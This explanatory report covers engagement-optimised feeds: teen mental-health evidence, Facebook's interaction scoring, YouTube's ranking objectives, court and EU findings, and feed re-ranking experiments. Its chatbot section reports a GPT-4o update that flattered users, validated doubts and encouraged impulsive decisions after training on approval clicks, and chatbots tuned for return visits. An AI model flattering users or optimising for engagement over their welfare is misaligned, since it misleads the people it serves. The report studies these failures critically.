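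The researchers think the design of the platforms may explain the contrast. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram show idealised images, use recommendation algorithms and encourage long sessions, while Snapchat and WhatsApp mainly carry private messages between people who know each other. But the ratings and the hours come from the same evening, so teenagers' feelings could be affecting their use of the platforms instead. A teenager may watch more TikTok after a miserable day, and one who feels close to friends will message them more. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, points out that the researchers' paper calls the study descriptive, despite its frequent use of the word "effect".

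### The dispute over adolescents' mental health

Researchers disagreed publicly in 2026 about how to read the wider evidence. Haidt and Rausch argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* (*World Happiness Report*, 2026) that seven lines of evidence, from surveys to natural experiments, show that social media isn't reasonably safe for children and adolescents. Their critics think the associations are too small, or the evidence that they are causal too weak, to support that conclusion.

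Haidt and Rausch's side has the stronger experiments. After Babel, Haidt's newsletter, cites a 2026 meta-analysis of 35 studies with 7,160 college-age participants, by Lopes and colleagues, some of them from Haidt's research group. It found that giving up or cutting down on social media for at least a week reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.27. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), a separate meta-analysis of ten trials, put the reduction in depression at 0.25 after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. After Babel argues that such effects aren't trivial, because school programmes to prevent depression achieve about the same.

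These pooled effects are around four times as large as the effect of leaving Facebook in the biggest experiment. Part of the gap may be because participants in that study gave up only Facebook and could still use other platforms. The control group also gave up Facebook for a week, which may have reduced the tendency of people who know they are on a "detox" to report feeling better. The smaller figure is therefore probably the better guide for adults in general.

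Neither figure comes from the age group at the centre of the argument. In *‘We cannot ban our way out of a youth mental health crisis’*, Neff Lind (2026) reviewed the restriction experiments with colleagues and found none that included anyone under 16. In 40% of the adult studies, restriction had no effect or a harmful one, such as more loneliness. That count probably makes the evidence for restriction look weaker than it is, since small trials often miss a small benefit, but the lack of participants under 16 is a more serious problem.

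Studies of younger adolescents have to follow them over time. The sceptics' best study, *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other over time* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester once a year for three years, starting at about age 12. It tested whether pupils who used social media more than usual for them had more emotional difficulties than usual for them a year later. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* reports that they did not, whether the use was active or passive.

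A smaller Australian study, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 1,195 people in Melbourne through annual surveys. High depressive symptoms a year later were more common among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour, by about 6 people in every 100. For girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was about 11 in 100, with a plausible range of 3 to 19.

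Both results can be right. The Melbourne study compares heavy users with light users and adjusts for the differences it recorded, but an unrecorded difference, such as trouble at home, could still explain the result. The Manchester study avoids this problem by comparing pupils with themselves. But if a pupil is always online a lot and always a little worse off for it, this method counts that as normal for the pupil rather than as harm. Neither study would detect a period of poor wellbeing in spring that ended before the autumn survey.

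A more general reason for caution about both is that when Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own Facebook and Instagram data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

International comparisons are also inconclusive. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), life evaluations among under-25s have fallen by an average of 0.86 points out of 10 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand since 2006–2010, but young people have become happier in 85 of 136 countries. Social media can't be the whole explanation for the fall, although it may do more damage in some places than in others.

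Haidt and Rausch also point to direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion, in which someone threatens to release a victim's sexual images. These harms can be devastating for a minority without changing the average, so the Manchester result isn't evidence against them. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt and Hancock disagree about how much social media contributes to the mental health crisis, but they are building a regular survey together of the harms teenagers encounter on each platform.

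Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s may provide better evidence on the age group that the experiments left out. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) reports that Jeff Hancock's laboratory at Stanford is helping to evaluate the ban. Unlike the paid experiments, the ban also applies to a teenager's friends, so it could show what happens when a whole group leaves. But in a survey before the ban, only one in four teenagers planned to stop using social media, so many groups may have stayed.

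### Harm from the service and harm from the feed

Even proof that a service harms its users wouldn't show that optimising its feed causes the harm. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranking algorithm, but also their friends' photographs, their groups, the advertisements and the arguments in the comments. Any of these could affect their mood.

Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which found that Facebook worsened college students' mental health as it spread between campuses in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so a ranking algorithm can't have been responsible. Students comparing themselves with one another might have been enough to cause the harm.

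The self-control estimates have the same limitation. They cover web browsers, which don't have a single feed to optimise, and people in the same survey also reported self-control problems with food, exercise and saving. An optimiser may make a temptation stronger, but the 31% figure doesn't show by how much. Likewise, the students' fear of missing out depends on where their friends are, and it could trap them even on a platform that showed every post in chronological order.

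The Dutch results fit the idea that feeds do more harm than messaging, but the platforms differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of ranking. Gauthier and colleagues came closer to isolating it with an experiment on X and found no detectable change in well-being. However, their comparison that switched the algorithm on was small enough to miss an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook.

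A more direct test would change only what the ranking rewards, then measure users' mood, regret and demand for limits. To detect a collective trap as well, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole schools or campuses at once and include students who don't use the service.

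## What companies' own tests and records show

Companies that run feeds could run this more direct test, because they control the ranking and can show different versions to different people. They already run thousands of experiments, though usually to answer other questions. In an A/B test, the simplest kind, software splits users at random between the current product and a changed version, then compares the two groups on a chosen metric.

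The company usually ships the winning variant, and the next change has to beat it, so the process is an optimiser even when people write every variant by hand. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) lists "fitness function" among the names for the metric that decides a test, a term programmers also use for the score in simulated evolution. The people who propose changes are poor at guessing which will win. Only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve, and about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to a change in the business.

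Microsoft tested six designs for a "Find a home" box on its property site, where it earned a fee whenever the box sent a visitor to a partner's site. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10%, and Microsoft chose it without considering whether more visitors found a home. Harm can go unnoticed in the same way, because a test records only what people choose to measure.

### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

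During one experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a software fault gave some users very poor results. Queries per person rose by more than 10%, and revenue per person by more than 30%. People who hadn't found what they wanted searched again, and clicked on more advertisements because these now looked relevant compared with the results. Bing's executives had made share of all searches and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the fault counted as an improvement by those measures.

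Kohavi and colleagues traced the problem by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experimenter fixes the number of users, so a test can't improve it. Queries per session should fall, provided people still find what they came for. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back with new questions. Bing made sessions per user a key part of the metric it uses to decide its tests. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in a later textbook that Bing weighs revenue against this and other measures of users' experience, because maximising revenue alone could lead a site to cover its pages with advertisements.

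The figures below are invented and assume that each session is one task, such as finding a train time.

| Search results | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Worse, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Worse, after people take some tasks elsewhere | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| Better, at first | 10 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Better, after people bring more tasks | 12 | 1.8 | 21.6 |

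A company that judged a short test by the number of queries would ship the worse results and reject the better ones. Sessions per user eventually falls with worse results and rises with better ones, but it doesn't change at first, so the test has to run long enough for people to change their habits.

Revenue is a less reliable safeguard. If the worse results kept earning 30% more per session, they would stay profitable until people cut their sessions by about 23%. Kohavi and colleagues compare the fault to a shop raising its prices, which is profitable until customers go to a competitor. Revenue protects users much less when they have no alternative.

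A rise in sessions per user is weaker evidence of satisfaction on a feed than on a search engine. People usually open a search engine with a question, but may open TikTok out of habit or fear of missing out. Meta also uses the number of sessions as its main measure for tuning Instagram's ranking.

The fault in Bing was an accident, not the result of an algorithm's search, and it happened to improve the metric. It is good evidence that a harmful change can score well on a live product, but it doesn't show that an optimiser would have found the change.

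### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff feared that they might eventually stop using the site. The company responded in January 2018 by ranking its News Feed for "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly that the change would be good for people's well-being and that they would spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes internal documents that also give the fall in engagement as a motive.

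Staff put the first version together in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment was worth 30, and a comment of about five words could qualify. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

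So a stranger's five-word insult earned a post 9 points, the same as a kind reply of that length. If an interaction between friends counted in full, that was as much as nine friends' likes. Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people about which interactions they found meaningful, but Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that the research seemed limited, because the document mentions no questions about what the posts and comments contained.

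The change met the business's needs by slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 note in which time spent looking at the News Feed had risen. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

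That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive work was spreading furthest. One post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that BuzzFeed staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

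These accounts fit the adversarial version of Goodhart's law. The witnesses weren't neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own attacks. But Facebook's researchers found the same pattern in the company's data, reporting in November 2018 that links to each of 14 popular publishers and sites, including BuzzFeed, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. This doesn't prove that the ranking made publishers nastier, because upsetting news could cause both the comments and the clicks, but it does show that publishers had a reason to be nastier.

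Facebook's angry reaction has the best-documented history. When Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes, a staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Merrill and Oremus's Washington Post investigation, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021).

| Date | What happened to the angry reaction |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Facebook counts every reaction emoji as five likes |
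| 2018 | It cuts all reactions to four likes |
| 2019 | Its data scientists find that posts drawing angry reactions are unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news |
| July 2019 | Staff propose cutting several reactions to one like or nothing |
| Late 2019 | The company rejects a worldwide change at the last minute |
| 2020 | It cuts all reactions to one and a half likes, then sets "angry" to zero in September |

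After the final cut, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. Activity may have held steady because angry reactions were much rarer than likes. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions were worth only 3.4% as much as likes across the whole site, though they could matter a great deal on a post that enraged people.

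Facebook also had safeguards outside the score, but a high enough score could make them ineffective. If its software flagged a post as harmful, Facebook could cut the post's score in half. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few scored as much as a billion, so even half that score put them at the top of people's feeds.

Facebook resisted another fix for longer. Its ranking boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it. According to her notes on the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI [the interaction score]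 impact". In August 2021, the company announced wider tests of a feed that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had a team to find such cases.

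### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube found a similar problem earlier and changed its objective within about a year. In 2011, its engineers were training the recommendation system to maximise clicks. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Cristos Goodrow, who ran the system, describes people who searched for footage of a fight, clicked on a picture of a punch and got a man in his living room talking about the fight. They then tried another video, and the system counted each click as a success, much as Bing counted repeated searches.

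In March 2012, YouTube started ranking by watch time instead, and views fell by about 20% in a day. Just as many people kept visiting, and they watched for longer. Some people who had been making a living from misleading videos rang Goodrow to complain. The change also made the system optimise viewing over a longer period. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told video makers that it would suggest videos that increased viewing over the rest of the visit as well as on the next click.

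The company assumed in the same announcement that people who watched more were happier. That is a better guess than assuming that people who click more are happier, but the model of impulsive users shows how it can fail. Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube later accepted that some watch time is worth little. According to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Because few people answer, a model predicts how everyone else would have rated each video.

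YouTube supplements the surveys by demoting videos that come close to breaking its rules, since someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It reports that demoting tabloid-style videos increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. As with Facebook's angry reaction, limiting something harmful did not reduce engagement. Both results come from the companies' own data, and neither shows that this usually happens.

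YouTube's engineers switched to watch time after noticing that their previous objective was failing viewers. The switch also suited YouTube's business, because people who watch for longer see more advertisements.

### Chatbots tuned to bring people back

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, has published some of the most direct evidence on optimising chatbots for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues describe training a model on users' behaviour to predict which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one this model scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the company estimated that retention rose by more than 30%.

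These tests ran a real optimiser on real people, and they show that a simple method can make a chatbot hard to leave. They do not establish that it harmed anyone, because conversation length and retention can be the same for someone who enjoyed the company and someone who stayed up too late.

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is a clearer case of a chatbot getting worse. The company released the update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the new version had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believed can favour agreeable answers. It also believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which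 had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal release tests measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it rewarded user approval, as the training had. Williams and colleagues had produced similar behaviour in simulation the year before.

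In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since described a much faster way to search for engaging chatbots. An A/B test of Meta's assistant takes seven days, and there are more candidate chatbots than test slots. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a user will come back within six hours of a conversation. They run each candidate on 4,832 stored conversations, score its replies with this model, and combine the average score with other information to forecast the result of an A/B test. Over 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the forecast was never in the wrong direction when both it and the experimental result were clear.

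The raw score did much worse. In one earlier batch, it got the direction wrong in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability. The combined forecast got all 22 right, mainly because it accounted for which model was more capable. A score trained to predict return visits was therefore a poor guide even to engagement until the researchers checked it against experiments.

Li and colleagues say openly that the "optimization target is not user welfare", and they warn that tuning a chatbot towards that target could reward needlessly long interactions. The six-hour measure doesn't show whether someone returned because the assistant was useful. Someone whose first answer was wrong may well come back to ask again, which is the same problem Bing had. The researchers therefore recommend using the forecast only to decide which candidates to test, and using experiments and human review to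 decide what to release. But those experiments also measure engagement, so protecting users' welfare depends on the reviewers.

### What courts and regulators have found

Lawsuits have made more internal records public, mostly about young people. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Hers was the first of thousands of similar cases to reach trial. In the second, TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenage plaintiffs, and Meta did the same in October. At the end of that month, Snapchat's owner, Snap, was the only remaining defendant. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

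A larger case, in Oakland, ended in its second week when Meta agreed in August to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) lists the terms, which include daily time limits for children, no notifications during school hours and an independent auditor. The judge indicated she would probably approve the deal but wanted more time to read it, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026).

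Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, so the testimony is more informative. George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, told jurors that the company had forbidden his team to make safety settings the default for teenagers because it feared they would spend less time on the app. Arturo Béjar, a former engineer, testified that users experienced 100 to 400 times as much harm as Meta's usual measure recorded, because that measure counted only content that broke the company's rules. The Los Angeles Times article *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026) reports both accounts, along with Meta's reply that it had taken steps to protect children.

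New Mexico won its case against Meta. Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* reports that a jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March. In August, the judge added $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, which still allows about three hours a day. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

These cases provide only limited evidence about ranking. The Los Angeles plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which people designed. A negligence verdict means that a company took too little care. It doesn't establish whether a learning system found a harmful strategy or how much of a plaintiff's illness came from the feed.

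In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large platforms. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a loop in which people who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believe this is the first time any regulator has directly challenged a large platform's engagement-based recommendations.

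The Commission says TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their use of the "not interested" button. Someone who can't look away from videos about weight loss may therefore keep getting them, even after repeatedly asking for fewer. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users ask for and suggests that it stop using viewing time as a signal altogether.

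The Commission had already made preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design in February and over the protection of minors in July, as Isola (2026) recounts in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. Neither those findings nor the November ones are final decisions. TikTok can still respond, and if the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives people direct control over what they see.

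A finding that TikTok broke the law would also not prove that its feed harmed users. The law requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission can establish a breach by showing that TikTok did this badly, without showing that the feed made any particular person ill.

### Did the program find the harm, or did the owner choose it?

Much of this could be blamed on managers. If Facebook's executives had memos describing the damage and kept using the score anyway, they chose the outcome, and saying that an optimiser "discovered" it gives them an excuse.

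The objection is right about some of the cases. If Volichenko's testimony is accurate, managers predicted that safer default settings for teenagers would reduce time on the app and refused to allow them. In that case, no program discovered anything about the settings, and a company that had never used machine learning could have made the same decision.

In other cases, the optimiser found the harmful behaviour before the owner decided what to do about it. YouTube's engineers set the system to maximise clicks, and it learned to recommend misleading videos, which they didn't want. OpenAI's staff weren't trying to build a model that flattered users. The owner can still be responsible for keeping a harmful behaviour that the optimiser found.

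| Case | Group | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's poor results | Unforeseen | Recognised a fault and chose a better metric |
| YouTube's misleading videos | Noticed and corrected | Replaced clicks with watch time |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Noticed and corrected | Began withdrawing the update after three days |
| Facebook's angry reaction | Noticed and kept, then corrected | Set it to zero about 14 months after staff first proposed a cut |
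| Facebook's boost for reshares | Noticed and kept | Removed it for civic and health posts, but not generally |
| Meta's settings for teenagers | Noticed and kept, according to testimony | Agreed to new protections in a settlement |

The groups overlap, because the YouTube and GPT-4o problems were also unforeseen at first. Chai's chatbot doesn't belong in any group, since its published tests couldn't have detected a harm. TikTok's feed may turn out to be another case in which the company noticed a harm and kept it. The Commission says TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but that claim is still in dispute.

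In the documented cases, companies corrected harms readily when doing so helped the business or hurt it little. YouTube's correction increased watch time. Facebook lost no activity when it stopped counting anger reactions, although nobody could be sure of that beforehand. It resisted changing the reshare boost, which Zuckerberg expected would hurt the business. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits companies ultimately deciding by the metric.

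Zuckerberg's condition for the reshare change shows how a manager can become part of the optimisation loop. Staff could reduce harm as long as the interaction score didn't suffer much, so the company as a whole was still selecting for the score. That doesn't reduce his responsibility because, unlike a headline-testing system, which can't represent a reader's regret, he had heard from a team whose job was to explain the problem.

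Competition also puts pressure on managers, because teenagers may move to rival platforms if only one platform limits their time. Meta made this argument when it settled, and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. About $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depends on their doing so and paying a matching sum. The argument suits Meta's interests, but competition does give platforms a reason not to limit teenagers' time unless their rivals do too.

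The remedy depends on whether the company knew about the harm. Companies can catch more unforeseen harms by measuring more things and listening to testers who say something feels off. Better measurement won't fix a harm that managers already know about and profit from. Somebody has to make that harm more expensive to continue, as the fines and settlements may do.

### Which records become public

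These documents are not a fair sample of what companies do. The newspaper reports are based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, took and disclosed to US regulators and Congress. Seventeen news organisations obtained redacted copies, and journalists chose the most newsworthy. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents about ranking, describes them as "unfiltered, if fragmented". In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers pick the documents that help their case. The Oakland lawsuit settled early, so jurors never heard most of the evidence from either side.

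This selection can badly distort estimates of how often companies fix the harms they notice. Suppose a company notices 100 harmful effects of its tests, quietly fixes 90 and leaves 10 in place. If the public learns about all 10 that it left but only nine that it fixed, the company appears to leave more than half of them in place, when the true share is one in ten. The leaked memos are strong evidence that Facebook knew about particular harms, but they can't show how often it, or any other company, responds well.

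Companies' own accounts tend to favour the company. YouTube published the test in which demoting tabloid-style videos increased watch time, and would have had little reason to publish one in which a similar change reduced it. OpenAI's account is more self-critical, but the company wrote it after users had noticed the flattery.

The evidence is also biased towards companies that study their effects, because a company that never measures a harm has no record of it to leak. In an internal chat from 2023, Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained that lawyers had removed figures on teenagers' exposure to content about suicide and eating disorders from a presentation to executives, because the executives might later have to testify about them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied that this was a cover-up. But if lawsuits mainly punish companies for what they wrote down,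 the safest response is to stop studying harms. The European law discourages this, because it also allows companies to be fined for failing to look for them.

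## Experiments that change what a feed rewards

Outside researchers can test a new ranking on a live feed without the company's help. The platform has to send its posts to the user's browser, where an extension (a small program the user installs) can rearrange them.

### Re-ranking a feed in the browser

When someone opens a feed, the web page requests a batch of posts from the platform's servers. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepts the reply and sends the top 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' own server. Software there scores the posts, mostly with language models, then reorders them, removes some or adds others. The page displays the new list as if it had come from the platform, and this repeats with each new batch as the user scrolls.

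Unlike a switch to a chronological feed, the extension leaves the platform's choice of candidate posts and its safety filters in place. However, it works only in desktop browsers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The platform's software also has the same objective as before and keeps learning from the user's clicks.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray's team tested five new ways of ranking feeds, three from a competition it held and two of its own. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to the platforms' normal ranking. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

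| Ranking | What it does | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Lower, not significant |
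| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political or social issues with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Adds stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the drop reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party.

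On its own, this result would be fairly weak evidence. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, but they share a control group, so an unusual control group would have shifted all five estimates together.

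People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A four-question index of recent experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, and the researchers detected no change in well-being. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings caused most of the worsening. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own commentary, suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant to read, or that the rankings needed more testing with users.

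The team doesn't know why use of X went up. Stafford (2026) speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had already gone too far in promoting infuriating posts, so a calmer feed was a relief. If so, X's ranking was failing even by the measure of time spent. But another attempt at a calmer feed, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X.

### Ten days with more or fewer hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier extension experiment that changed only how much political hostility people saw. The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts with at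 least four, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved posts flagged as hostile far down the feed, and in the other it added about 11 more of them a day. People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs. In brief surveys inside the feed, anger was about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points higher among those who saw more. The changes in emotion had faded by the survey after the experiment.

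Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.11 from Piccardi and colleagues, but the first figure measures the change in the gap between the parties, while the second measures only the change in warmth towards the other side. The ten-day study is still the clearer evidence of cause, because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. It also suggests why chronological feeds didn't reduce polarisation in the earlier experiments, since they could still contain hostile posts from accounts people followed.

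Moving hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they posted. People liked and reposted slightly less when they saw fewer hostile posts and slightly more when they saw more, but these differences could be due to chance. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts in general did draw more engagement, so a ranking that rewards engagement could promote hostile posts merely by promoting political ones.

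### Does toxic content raise engagement?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. For six weeks, their extension hid toxic posts and comments from some of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It hid anything that software predicted at least three in ten human raters would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that people might leave the discussion. This removed about 7% of what those users would have seen.

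Engagement, measured by an index of time spent, posts viewed, reactions, advertisements seen and similar measures, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, people spent 1.3 minutes (9%) less a day and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mainly social media that the extension didn't filter, such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

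Hiding any posts might have reduced people's use, because it left them slightly less to read. The main experiment couldn't rule this out, as it had no group whose posts were hidden at random. But in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

Participants in the survey experiment also said how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. They seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, though the evidence is only suggestive. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version. A click on the comments can therefore come from someone who would rather not have seen the post or from someone who enjoyed it.

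### The filter that made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. A similar filter ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and the analysis covered 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people above the usual cut-off for moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

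This study did include a group with randomly hidden posts, and their symptoms didn't change, so the disruption of hiding posts can't explain the result. The researchers think the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centres on topics.

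The size of the effect is a reason for caution, because it is two and a half times the improvement from leaving Facebook altogether in the largest deactivation experiment. The 664 people are fewer than half of those who enrolled, although dropping out was unrelated to the filter. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through, so that result is based on fewer people. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being from their rankings, including one that moved toxic posts down without hiding them.

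If the result holds up, toxicity is itself a poor proxy for harm. A filter that scores only the words treats a stranger's insult the same as a friend's angry post about a shared cause. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts so that users can decide whether to read them, or moderating posts by friends more lightly than those by influencers and institutions.

### How much engagement does a better feed cost?

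How much these changes reduce use depends on the change and the platform. Moving hostile posts on X reduced use little or not at all, while hiding toxic posts on Facebook reduced the time people spent there by almost a tenth. In an experiment with 5 million users of a TikTok-like app in India, Kalra (2024) found that recommending posts at random reduced exposure to toxic posts about minorities by 27% but cut use by 35%. Much of that drop in use probably came from worse recommendations in general, so it is better evidence of how much personalisation increases use than of how much removing hateful posts would reduce it.

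Facebook, at least, therefore faces a trade-off between engagement and reducing toxic content, but this trade-off doesn't always hold. The rise in use of X shows that a platform can sometimes reduce polarisation and gain engagement at the same time. The trade-off is worse for a company acting alone, because some of the user time it loses goes to rivals.

Changing a feed can also improve one part of users' welfare while harming another. Add News reduced polarisation but worsened people's experiences, and the toxicity filter made users' own posts more civil but may have made the users lonelier. A designer willing to give up engagement would still have to choose between these goals.

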